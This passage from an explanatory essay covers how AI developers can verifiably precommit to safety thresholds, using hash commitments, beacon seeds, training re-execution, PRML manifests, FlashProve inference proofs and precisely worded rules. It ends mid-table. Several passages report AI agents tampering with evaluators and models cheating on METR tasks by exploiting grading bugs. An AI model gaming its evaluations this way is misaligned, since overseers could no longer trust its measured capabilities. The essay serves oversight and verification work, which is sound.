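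"Before training" could have meant an even earlier date, depending on the training run. OpenAI held back several larger runs, all for future versions of Astra. A threshold from 20 August might precede the next reinforcement-learning run, but it could not precede the training of the Astra model that OpenAI had assessed by 7 August.

A developer should also leave a clear gap between the commitment and the run. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that, for three of its predictions, training began about a minute after registration, according to the clocks of two different machines. If one clock was wrong by two minutes, training could have started first. A gap of several days removes this problem with little inconvenience.

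### Showing that the run started late

Haber and Stornetta noticed that timestamps normally rule out only backdating. A document could still be older than its timestamp unless the timestamp is part of creating it. They imagined a telephone switch that needed information from the previous call to connect the next one, so that no call could predate the one before it. Similarly, proving that a training run came after the commitment requires the run to use an input that did not exist before the commitment.

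Recording the commitment in the run's log provides some evidence that the commitment came first. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, saved the rules for one series of experiments 18 seconds before launching it. The log contains the identifier of that saved version, which nobody could have known before the rules existed. Bronder argues that forging the order would mean fabricating hours of records. But the identifier is in the log's header and has no effect on the experiment, so a forger could take a log from an earlier run and change the header before any outsider saw it.

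Panossian's experiment depended on random bits that were published only after the plan was sealed. Panossian used 16 of these bits to decide which form of instructions went where. They came from one particular output of the Randomness Beacon, a service of the US standards institute NIST that publishes a signed, unpredictable value every minute. Each bit chose between only two arrangements, so in principle a cheat could still have collected the answers for both in advance with about twice as many model calls. There is no sign that this happened, and a 256-bit training seed leaves far too many possibilities to prepare for.

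A seed is the number from which a program generates all its "random" choices. The following procedure puts a beacon value into the seed of a training run. It is a new sketch made from well-known parts, and it has not been published or tested as a protocol.

1. On 10 March, the developer publishes and timestamps its commitment c. It also announces which beacon value it will use, say the one due at noon UTC on 14 April.
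2. When the beacon publishes that value, R, the developer computes the seed s = H(c, R, d). Here d is the digest of a file that lists the training code, the data and, for reinforcement learning, the starting weights. All three parts have fixed lengths, so nobody can shift the boundaries between them.
3. A standard program expands s into the random numbers that the run needs. In pretraining, these set the initial weights and the order of the data. In reinforcement learning, they set the order of the tasks and the random choices that the model makes in its attempts.
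4. The developer saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights and the training state, before the first update and at regular intervals afterwards. It hashes each checkpoint and timestamps the digest the same day.

In pretraining, the initial weights depend on s, which depends on R, and nobody knew R before noon on 14 April, so the run cannot have begun earlier. If the first checkpoint after an update has a timestamp from 16 April, the run must have started between those dates. The proof still holds if the run is delayed until June, since it would still begin after the commitment.

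Because c is part of the seed, the run also depends directly on the commitment. A developer that trained first would have to find a c that produced the seed it had already used, which is as hard as reversing the hash function. This establishes the order without a clock. The beacon value adds a calendar date, and it stops the developer from trying thousands of salts in March to find a seed it likes. To guard against a beacon operator who leaks R early, the developer can hash in a value from a second, unrelated source. The seed then stays unpredictable as long as at least one of the two values does.

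### Checking that the run used the seed

So far, the evidence shows only that the developer computed s and some starting weights after 14 April. The developer could save those weights without using them and instead continue training a model from February. To rule this out, a checker has to repeat some of the training to establish that each checkpoint came from the one before it.

Research on this began as work on verifying how models were trained. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of a model's weights, so that a developer could later prove to inspectors how it had trained the model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for ways to prove which data had produced a model, and included a method for a developer to commit to its random seed in advance. The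 sketch above adds the threshold commitment and the later beacon value to the seed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats partial re-execution as one part of a larger verification system. A checker would take a declared checkpoint, repeat a stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The paper lists detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open problem.

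The cost depends on how much training the checker repeats. If the log has 1,000 equal intervals, repeating ten of them takes about 1% of the original computation, or $1 million for a run that cost $100 million. Ten random checks would probably catch a developer that had faked 200 intervals, since the chance of missing all 200 is about 11%. But if the developer swapped in its February model during a single interval, ten random checks would have only a 1% chance of catching the swap.

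Checkers can do better by starting with the intervals where the weights moved furthest, because replacing freshly initialised weights with a finished model changes them enormously. A swap is harder to spot in reinforcement learning, which usually changes the weights much less and starts from a model that is already capable.

Storage is another expense. For a model with a trillion parameters, a checkpoint might take 14 terabytes, so 1,000 of them would fill 14 petabytes. The digests take almost no space, but nobody can restart training from them. The developer could keep fewer checkpoints, but each check would then take longer and cost more.

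The checker also needs the model, the data and the code, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues expect this kind of analysis to need separate, physically secured computing clusters that both sides trust. A member of the public can check the timestamps and recompute the seed, but would have to rely on an auditor for the rest.

Finally, repeating a computation doesn't always give the same result. Different chips can round numbers differently, and small differences can grow. When Xu and Chen ran one model on a second type of graphics processor, 58% of its outputs changed, although their conclusions did not. A checker who insists on identical checkpoints may wrongly accuse an honest developer, but allowing some difference leaves room for small manipulations. In reinforcement learning, one different word can change the rest of an attempt, so the developer should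 save the attempts and let the checker repeat only the scoring and the updates.

### Earlier runs that nobody declared

Even a perfect check covers only the run that the developer discloses. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model in February and it scores 47%. In March the developer commits to a threshold of 50%. In April it trains a new model on the same data with the beacon seed, and that model scores about the same. Every timestamp, seed and checkpoint is genuine, but the developer already knew roughly what the April model would score when it chose the threshold.

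Cheating this way would double the cost of a large pretraining run. A smaller rehearsal would cost much less and might predict the score well enough. A secret reinforcement-learning run on the same starting model could also cost less than repeating the pretraining.

A seed can't reveal a rehearsal, because the declared run doesn't depend on the rehearsal. Baker and colleagues treat checking declared uses of computing power and showing that no undeclared ones exist as separate tasks. The second requires accounting for everything that known data centres did and looking for hidden data centres. They suggest security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power use. Much of this technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. Their study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and a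 modest rehearsal could be smaller than that.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware and could begin much sooner. A secret frontier run would involve engineers who know when it began, and any of them could report it. Baker and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

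## What a later reveal proves

In August the invented developer publishes the exact file that it hashed in March, with the salt at the top, and its model's result of 94 correct answers out of 200. Anyone can now check whether the threshold in that file is the one the developer committed to:

1. Get the March digest from the timestamp token or the public log. The copy in the developer's August announcement won't do, because a developer that changed its threshold in July would print a digest to match.
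2. Hash the revealed file and compare all 64 characters of the two digests. If checkers looked only at the first eight, a developer could write a new text and try different salts until those eight agreed. That takes about 4.3 billion attempts, or seven minutes on a laptop that computes ten million hashes a second.
3. Separate the salt from the text by the method that the developer announced in March, for example after byte 32.
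4. Check that the timestamp token contains this digest, that its signature is valid, and that its date is earlier than the start of the run.
5. Read the rule and apply it to the reported result. The model's 94 correct answers are below the rule's 100, so the developer may release it without the extra safeguards.
6. Compare the details. The report should describe the same version of the test, the same scoring, and the model from the run that the rule names.

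If the digests differ, the reveal has failed, whatever the developer's explanation. If they match but the report describes another version of the test, the reveal proves what the developer's rule was and that the developer didn't follow it. If the threshold in the file is 45%, the commitment shows that the developer should have added the safeguards.

### The premises behind the conclusion

Suppose everything agrees. The checker would like to conclude that the verdict followed a rule that the developer fixed before it had the evidence. She needs seven premises to get there:

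1. The revealed salt and text produce the published digest.
2. The digest was public by time t.
3. The training run began after t.
4. The developer made no other commitment for that run.
5. The text determines a verdict for whatever result the test gives.
6. The people who wrote the rule did not already know the outcome.
7. The reported result came from the model and the test that the rule names.

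The cryptography secures only premise 1, and the timestamp secures only premise 2. A stronger hash function would not support the other five. Showing when the run started takes evidence such as a late seed and checkpoints. The argument would fail, even if every digest matched, if the developer had made a second digest for a 40% threshold, used a phrase like "significant uplift" instead of a number, or held a secret rehearsal in February.

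The conclusion needs all seven premises, so small doubts add up. If the checker is certain of the first two and 90% confident in each of the others, and treats them as independent, she should put the chance that all seven hold at about 59%. But the doubts are linked, since a developer willing to hide an early run would probably hide a second digest too. This makes it more likely that all seven hold, but it also means that if she catches the developer in one lie, she should be less confident in the other premises.

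The commitment still makes cheating harder. Without a commitment, a developer can publish "50%" and stay silent about when it chose the number, but a dishonest developer that has made one must tell a specific lie, such as giving a false start date or denying that another digest exists. A single employee with an email that contradicts the lie could expose it.

### PRML

An open format for commitments of this kind already exists. Cüneyt Öztürk drafted PRML, short for Pre-Registered ML Manifest, in the spring of 2026, and the falsify tool puts it into practice. Its user writes a manifest, a short text file with nine required fields. The blog post *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* prints a sample for a test on credit defaults:

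| Field | Value in the sample | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| version | prml/0.1 | Edition of the format |
| claim_id | 01900000-0000-7000-8000-000000000099 | Identifies the claim |
| created_at | 1 May 2026, 09:00 UTC | Date that the producer gives |
| metric | auroc | What the test measures, here how well the model separates two groups |
| comparator | >= | Whether the result must be above or below the threshold |
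| threshold | 0.85 | The level itself |
| dataset | credit-default-2026, with a SHA-256 digest | The test data |
| seed | 314159 | Fixes the random choices in the test |
| producer | studio-11.co | Who makes the claim |

The producer can type any date into created_at, so a checker should rely on an outside timestamp. A bare digest contains no evidence of who wrote the text, so a rival could copy the digest before the reveal and then present the revealed text as its own. The producer field prevents this by putting the producer's name inside the hashed text.

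The dataset digest in the sample is the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. It is presumably a harmless placeholder, but a real manifest with the same value would look equally valid. A checker has to hash the test data herself to find out whether the digest matches.

Locking a manifest takes one command. The program converts the file to canonical bytes, with the fields in a fixed order, hashes them with SHA-256 and saves the digest beside the manifest. After the test, the user runs a second command and types in the result. The program recomputes the digest and returns one of three verdicts. TAMPERED means the manifest no longer matches the saved digest. If it matches, the verdict is PASS if the result satisfies the threshold, and FAIL otherwise.

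In the example on the project's page, falsify locks a manifest with a threshold of 0.85 and produces a digest that begins 9cb2a71b. The tester enters a result of 0.934, and the verdict is PASS. Someone then changes the threshold to 0.80 and runs the same command. The new digest begins 77559d46, and the verdict is TAMPERED, although 0.934 clears both thresholds. The program can detect the change but can't detect the reason for it.

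The page also links to a real use of the format. On 11 October 2026 the testers fixed and timestamped six pass marks for SynthID-Text, an open-source watermark for AI-written text, before the main run of the test. They then reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met the marks.

PRML suits a claim about accuracy better than a safety threshold. The invented developer could enter "share of questions correct", "<" and "0.50", and PASS would then mean that the model stayed below the threshold. But none of the manifest's required fields records what the developer will do if the model reaches 50%, who will judge the answers, or even which model the claim is about. The developer would have to commit to the full decision rule in a separate document.

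A verdict of TAMPERED can also be a false alarm. Öztürk wrote the software in Python and then in JavaScript, and *I implemented PRML in two languages* describes three cases in which the two versions gave different digests for the same manifest. JavaScript shortened a threshold of 1.0 to 1, put quotation marks around "==", and rounded the largest permitted seed to a number 385 higher. A later version in Rust wrote 0.000001 where Python wrote 1.0e-06. Öztürk has since made the rules stricter, and four versions of the software now agree on 21 published test cases. But all four come from the same project, and according to falsify's page, nobody outside it has written another.

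### Sealed manifests and the missing salt

By default, falsify's timestamping command puts the whole manifest in a public registry. This gives a developer a reliably dated preregistration but no secrecy. A sealed option publishes only the digest and its timestamps, so it is closer to the scheme for hiding a threshold until August.

However, falsify's page doesn't mention a secret salt when it describes the sealed option, and none of the nine required fields is a salt. Without one, someone could guess the threshold. PRML manifests are easier to guess than a long policy document because most of their wording is standard.

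The claim_id might protect the threshold by accident. The program generates it in UUIDv7 format, which combines the current time with up to 74 random bits. If the developer kept the identifier secret, an attacker with a laptop would need about 60 million years to try every possible value of the random bits for a single threshold. But people normally treat identifiers as public and quote them in emails, and the one in the printed sample is nearly all zeros. Öztürk has also suggested that an outside registrar could hand out consecutive identifiers so that a missing number would reveal an unpublished claim, but those identifiers would be easy to guess.

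A private test set would also help, because outsiders couldn't compute its digest, but the organisation that made the test could, and so could any other developer with a copy. A developer that needs secrecy should hash a file containing its own 256-bit salt and timestamp that digest instead of relying on the manifest's fields.

### What PRML leaves to others

The project documents most of its limits. According to falsify's page, a receipt can't show when the run took place, whether the reported result is true, or whether the threshold was the right one. The 0.934 in the example is a number that the tester typed. Öztürk (2026) adds in the notes to *falsify-js*, the JavaScript version, that the format doesn't enforce thresholds and can't stop a publisher from registering many claims and showing only the favourable ones.

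A receipt therefore covers the digest and its date, the first two of the seven premises. Anyone can test both without trusting the project, because the code is public and the receipts work offline. The project's view of how much receipts are needed calls for more caution, because Öztürk's company, Falsify OÜ, sells fixed-price services around the format, including a signed record of a customer's decision to accept an AI system. In August 2026 Öztürk also asked for up to $25,000 on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. The first $5,000 was to pay for an independent security review of the part of the software that makes commitments.

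According to the same appeal, the main remaining technical gap was the lack of "execution linkage", a standard way to connect a commitment with evidence from the run that settles it. Later versions of falsify include commands for this purpose, but according to the page, whoever ran the test still supplies the result.

### Connecting the result to the model

A developer with a bad score can report a different score, or test a weaker model and present the result as the stronger model's, without having to attack SHA-256.

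In March the model doesn't exist yet, so the rule can't include a digest of its weights. The rule can identify the model indirectly, for instance as the final checkpoint of the run whose seed depends on the commitment. After the run ends, the developer can publish a digest of that checkpoint before testing it. The developer then has to show that those weights produced the test answers and that it releases the same weights, or a version whose changes it has disclosed.

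One of PRML's add-ons records part of this connection. *falsify-inspect* (Öztürk, 2026) describes a tool for Inspect AI, an evaluation framework that the UK's AI Security Institute uses. The tester commits to the model version, the task and the number of questions along with the threshold, and the tool later checks the log of the test against them. If anyone changes the model version in the claim, the digest changes. But the version is only a name, such as "claude-3.5-sonnet@2025-10-01", which a developer could attach to other weights. The log is an ordinary file on the tester's computer, so a dishonest tester could edit it.

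The main tool can also produce a test record that includes a digest of the model's weights. The digest identifies the model more precisely than a name does, and an auditor with access to the weights could check it. The auditor would still have to take the developer's word that those weights gave the reported answers.

Digital signatures have the same weakness, because a provider that holds the key can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. Sharif proposes an internet standard in which a provider signs every output together with the model version, the training data and how it has deployed the model. Signing takes little compute, and it prevents an intermediary from changing an answer unnoticed. It also makes a false claim easier to attribute to the provider later.

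Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to take the provider's word. They show that a computation gave a particular output without revealing its private inputs, which here are the model's weights. Qu, Sun and colleagues developed such a system for language models in *zkGPT*, and *NANOZK* proves each layer of the model separately. Both are meant to protect customers from a provider that charges for an expensive model and secretly answers with a cheap one.

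### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that applies this idea to a model much larger than most people could run at home. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced models, built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, the small unit of text a model reads or writes.

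The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each reply, it then produces a proof that the committed model generated the text. A checker verifies the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights. If the provider used another model, the proof fails.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* lists the system's computing requirements. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and covers roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100, a high-end graphics processor (GPU), then proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request fills about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

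That overhead rules out using FlashProve for every customer's request, but a safety test is much smaller. If each of the invented developer's 200 questions took 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove all the answers in about 31 minutes. The proofs would fill less than four gigabytes, and a checker could verify them in about an hour. Models that reason at length use far more text. At 50,000 tokens a question, the proofs would take about 25 hours at the same speed, and probably longer, because each token takes more computation as the text grows. A company that trains frontier models could still easily afford that.

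The arithmetic is a bigger obstacle. Models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which computers round as they go, whereas FlashProve works on a version of Maverick that uses only integers and stores each weight in four bits. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from the ordinary version with the integer version's preferred tokens, and no reply matched all the way through. FlashProve can use a looser rule that accepts other tokens, but the proof then gives weaker assurance.

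A developer that wanted exact proofs would therefore have to test an integer version of its model and then persuade outsiders that this version was as capable as the released one. If the conversion lowered the score by a few percentage points, a model with a true score of 51% could have a provable score of only 48%. The rule could guard against this by specifying which version to test or by setting a lower threshold for a converted model.

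FlashProve's commitment is also separate from the SHA-256 digest of the final checkpoint. To connect the proof to the training run, an auditor would need access to the weights so that she could check the digest, repeat the conversion to integers and confirm that the result matches FlashProve's commitment. Members of the public could then check the proofs themselves.

The software needs more checking. The team used Lean, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol accepts only valid claims and keeps the weights secret. These guarantees cover a slow reference verifier but don't automatically extend to the fast one meant for everyday use. Help Net Security says the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. The published code is labeled an unmaintained research artifact, and UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve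 to verify AI responses* reports no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* describes the use most relevant to thresholds. An independent evaluator could confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves. Today an evaluator who tests a model over the internet generally has to trust the company about this.

### From answers to a score

Proving that a model gave certain answers does not prove that it scored 47%, because the program that marks the answers may be wrong or compromised. Öztürk's appeal on Manifund cites research on AI agents in which about half the episodes included attempts to tamper with the evaluator. Locking the evaluator prevented this tampering. A developer could commit to a digest of the marking program in March, and an auditor could run that exact program on the proved answers.

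The developer might also run the test several times and report the lowest score. If a model's answers are partly random, its score on a 200-question test can vary by about 3.5 percentage points either way. If a model averages 52%, the lowest of five attempts could easily be 48%. FlashProve could certify every answer in that attempt, and the reported score would still be below the developer's 50% threshold. The rule should state in advance how many attempts count and how to combine them.

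Outsiders can repeat the test on the released model, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's o3. This needs no new cryptography and would expose a large deception, such as a reported score of 47% for a model that scores 80%. It is unreliable in close cases, because chance affects the second score too. The released model may also refuse dangerous questions that the tested version would have answered, which lowers its score even if it is equally capable.

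### The quality of the threshold and the promised action

A reveal doesn't show that the threshold was low enough, since a developer can commit to 95% as easily as to 50%. The developer could date the commitment correctly, run the promised test honestly and reveal everything, but still have set the threshold so high that only a very dangerous model would reach it. Only people who understand both the test and the laboratory work can judge whether 50% leaves enough room for error. The reveal gives them the exact wording to criticise, but by August the developer may already have released the model.

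A reveal doesn't show that the developer kept its promise, either. If the model had answered 112 questions correctly and all seven premises held, the rule would clearly require the listed safeguards, but the developer could still release the model without them. *falsify-js* notes that PRML leaves enforcement to others, such as an audit firm or a regulator.

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, and they can test some of its safeguards by trying to get round them. A pause in training is harder to check because it happens inside the company. The public learned about OpenAI's pause and restart in August 2026 from the company's own posts.

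## Thresholds too vague to bind

Suppose the invented developer had hashed this sentence in March: "We will add safeguards if the model gives significant help with hazardous laboratory work." In August the digest would match and the timestamp would be valid. The developer could then say that 47% wasn't significant help, and nothing in the revealed text would contradict it.

Two outsiders can test whether a threshold is too vague if they know the field, have no stake in the outcome, and don't talk to the developer or to each other. Each reads the revealed text and the raw results, then decides whether the text requires the developer to act. If they could reasonably reach different answers, the hash has fixed the wording without fixing a decision. They need the raw results, meaning the individual answers and logs, because a summary score may already include the choice that they would disagree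 about.

Almost any threshold wording is clear enough to judge extreme results. If the model got every question wrong, two outside readers would agree that it gave no significant help. They are likely to disagree about some intermediate results, which are also where the developer has most reason to argue. Before it commits to the wording, the developer can find out how wide this disputed range is by making up 20 sets of results, showing them with the draft to two outsiders under a confidentiality agreement, and counting the disagreements.

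### How the frameworks word their thresholds

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's cyberattack threshold as significant assistance with high-impact attacks that cuts their cost by "an order of magnitude or more", or at least tenfold. This is more precise than "significant help" alone, but people applying the threshold also need to know what to compare the cost with. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without AI, $200,000 with last year's models and $60,000 with the new one. The new model cuts the cost about 17-fold compared with no AI, but only about threefold compared with last year's models. Two people using different baselines could therefore disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

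Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. But the framework doesn't define "meaningful". If 10% of novices complete a task with 2021 tools and 16% complete it with the model, experts would disagree about whether the difference is meaningful.

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets a numerical threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", but readers have already disagreed about whether the company has reached it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the threshold as having two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI automating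 research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The same week, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusually broad access to the company's data. Cotra read the assessment and the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

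The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main estimate: since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Two strangers could disagree about this result in several ways:

- The best estimate is slightly below 2, but the interval includes 2. The policy, as Cotra paraphrases it, doesn't say which matters.
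- The estimate was about 1.7 before METR counted Anthropic's most recent internal models. A reader who thinks that only released models should count would be further from the threshold.
- METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was unusually fast for part of that period, the "fastest sustained rate" was higher and the threshold is harder to reach.
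- The company can meet the first condition by expecting the acceleration, so a forecast might be enough.

This isn't a clean test of the wording, because Anthropic has data that Cotra lacks and companies choose their words carefully when they sell shares. But more data might not have settled the matter. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

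In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But it disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

### From a danger to a score

A test score is only a proxy for the danger that a framework describes. Someone still has to judge how closely the questions resemble the real task, whether the testers elicited the model's best performance, and how much a model with that score would help a real attacker, who also needs materials and a place to work. Two people could agree on the score and disagree about any of these.

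In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google wrote that the model's performance in cyber tests "has passed our early warning alert threshold" (quoted by Newman and colleagues). An early warning comes before the danger, so passing that threshold doesn't establish that the model has reached the dangerous level. Google still had to judge how far the model was from that level.

A developer can commit to a precise threshold that triggers only a further judgment. Suppose the committed rule is: "If the model scores 50% or more, our experts will assess whether it gives significant help with hazardous work." Any two people would agree on whether the model scored at least 50%, but the rule then requires only an assessment. A model could score 90% and the experts could still find its help insignificant.

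The rule binds only if the score itself triggers the safeguards, even when the developer's staff think the model is harmless. The developer will sometimes pay for safeguards that nobody needed, for example if the 200-question test rewards memorised facts that are of little use in a laboratory. A developer that finds this too expensive can choose a better test or a higher threshold in March.

### One model with several scores

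Even a numerical threshold is too vague to bind if the text doesn't say how to calculate the number. METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours.

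In June 2026, METR estimated this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Cheating here means passing a task without doing it as intended, for example by exploiting a bug in the program that scores it.

If a developer had committed to pause when a model's horizon reached 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold on the lowest figure and far above it on the other two. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, so how cheating is scored matters much more than whether the developer chose 30 or 50 hours.

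None of the three ways to score a cheated attempt is obviously wrong. A tester can count it as a failure because the model didn't show that it could do the work, or as a success because tricking the grading program is itself a worrying skill. She can also discard it as poor evidence either way. A developer that waited to see all three figures could choose the one that suited it and defend the choice honestly.

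The 40-hour threshold is also higher than METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR said in May 2026 that the tasks aren't reliable for horizons above 16 hours, because too few of them are long enough.

The harness (the software, tools and prompts a tester uses to run a model) can matter just as much. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives two scores for the same model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in working memory.

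If the threshold had been 80%, the developer could truthfully have said that Astra was below it, and a critic that it was above. The foundation prefers the standard harness for comparing models because it tests them under equal conditions. A safety test, however, is meant to find out what the model can do for someone who is trying hard, so the harness with the higher score is the better choice, provided that users could get similar features. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for anything dangerous, but dangerous-capability tests also run through a harness, and a rule that doesn't name one lets the developer choose one after seeing the results.

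### Writing the rule in full

The following rule replaces "We will add safeguards if the model gives significant help with hazardous laboratory work". It is an example for the invented developer, and each entry could reasonably be different.

| Element | What the rule says |
|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | The final checkpoint of the reinforcement-learning run named in this commitment |
| Test version | Version 2.1, 200 questions; the digests of the question file and the marking program are attached |
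| Harness | The attached program, with web search and a tool for running code |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers spend ten working days improving the prompts on 50 separate practice questions, then stop; the model may use up to 50,000 tokens a question |
| Number of runs | Five complete runs; the developer reports all five and uses the mean |
| Cheating | An answer that the model gets by cheating counts as correct |
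| Refusals | The tester puts the question to a version of the model trained not to refuse; if there is none, the refusal counts as correct |
| Confidence bound | The model reaches the threshold if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 50% or more; the formula is attached |
| Judge | A named outside laboratory applies the rule; a named substitute takes over if it withdraws |
| Action | The developer does not release the model until the listed safeguards pass the attached test |
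| Deadline | Testing ends within 14 days of the end of the run; the action takes effect as soon as the judge reports |
| Exceptions | The judge may order a repeat if the marking program is faulty, but must confirm the fault before seeing a corrected score |

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, is the hardest element to specify. Good engineers can produce much better prompts in ten days than poor engineers can. The rule fixes the amount of work and requires the developer to record it, but a developer that wanted a low score could assign its least able staff. A stricter rule would have the judge do the elicitation.

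How the tester counts refusals can change the verdict. Suppose that 20 of the invented model's 106 failures were refusals. The score is 94 out of 200, or 47%, if the tester counts them as wrong, and 94 out of 180, or 52%, if the tester leaves them out.

The confidence bound can change it too. For a mean score p on 200 questions, a simple formula for the upper end of the interval is

p + 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) / 200)

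If the five runs average 47%, the upper end is about 52.8%, so the model has reached the threshold even though its score is below 50%. The same is true for any mean above about 44.2%. Uncertainty therefore counts against release, and a developer that wants a 47% score to count as below the threshold has to use a larger test.

Whether a threshold applies to the best estimate or the upper bound matters more when the measurement is noisier. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The model would be well below a 40-hour threshold by the best estimate but above it by the upper bound.

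The entry for the action avoids the phrase "adequate safeguards" because it would make the rule vague again. The strangers could agree that the model had reached 50% but still disagree about whether the developer could release it, because they disagreed about whether its filters were adequate. So the safeguards need their own test, which specifies a threshold, the number of attempts and who will make them.

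A long rule can become unusable in ways that a short one can't. For example, the test's publisher may withdraw version 2.1, or the outside laboratory may close. If the text doesn't provide for this, the developer decides what happens. A sensible default is for the developer to treat the model as having reached the threshold until the judge says otherwise. The developer then has no reason to cause such a problem and will want to fix it quickly.

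### Override clauses

One sentence can undo all of this work. Suppose the invented developer adds: "The chief executive may waive these requirements where she judges the overall risk to be acceptable." Without the sentence, the rule is

act if score ≥ threshold

With it, the rule becomes

act if score ≥ threshold and the chief executive does not waive

If one person can waive the requirements at any score, no result forces the developer to act. The hash commitment would even help a developer that ignored its threshold, because revealing the committed rule would prove that the developer had followed it exactly.

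Real overrides usually come with conditions. OpenAI's April 2025 update allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective. Two strangers could agree on whether OpenAI had made a public acknowledgement, but would find it much harder to agree on the rest, particularly on which safeguards are "comparable".

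A developer may reasonably want an exemption for cases where a careless rival has already released an equally dangerous model, because its own restraint may then protect few people and do the company considerable harm. It can write the exemption more tightly by requiring an outside judge to confirm that the rival's model has reached the same threshold on the same test, limiting the exemption to 60 days, and committing to announce its use in advance. Some test results would then force the developer to act, and outsiders could tell which ones.

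Some overrides are harder to spot. A clause that lets staff replace the test once it is "no longer informative" allows them to discard it after a bad result. Putting "where practicable" before a deadline similarly allows them to miss it. To find these overrides, a reader can check who would make each judgment the text calls for and whether that person would benefit from the answer.

### Common limits based on perplexity

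The November 2026 proposals from OpenAI would apply thresholds to the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. They called perplexity, used with other evaluations, the most promising basis for setting those thresholds.

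To measure perplexity, a tester takes text that the model did not see in training and splits it into tokens. For each token, she records the probability that the model gave it on the basis of the tokens before it. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Perplexity is e^L. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, L is about 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as though the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions, so a limit would be a value developers agree not to go below.

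OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on the same text from its own codebase. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI reported major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at values below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7.

The measure has advantages as a basis for a decision rule. A computer calculates it from a fixed file, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. The model can't refuse, and there are no prompts to improve. Two people working independently with the same model, text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) should get almost exactly the same value.

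The difficulty starts when they have different models from different companies. Tokenizers split text differently, and L is an average per token. Imagine that two models predict the same 12,000-byte file equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 2,100 for each. The first company's tokenizer splits the file into 3,000 tokens and the second's into 3,500:

| | Tokens | Log-perplexity | Bits per byte |
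|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
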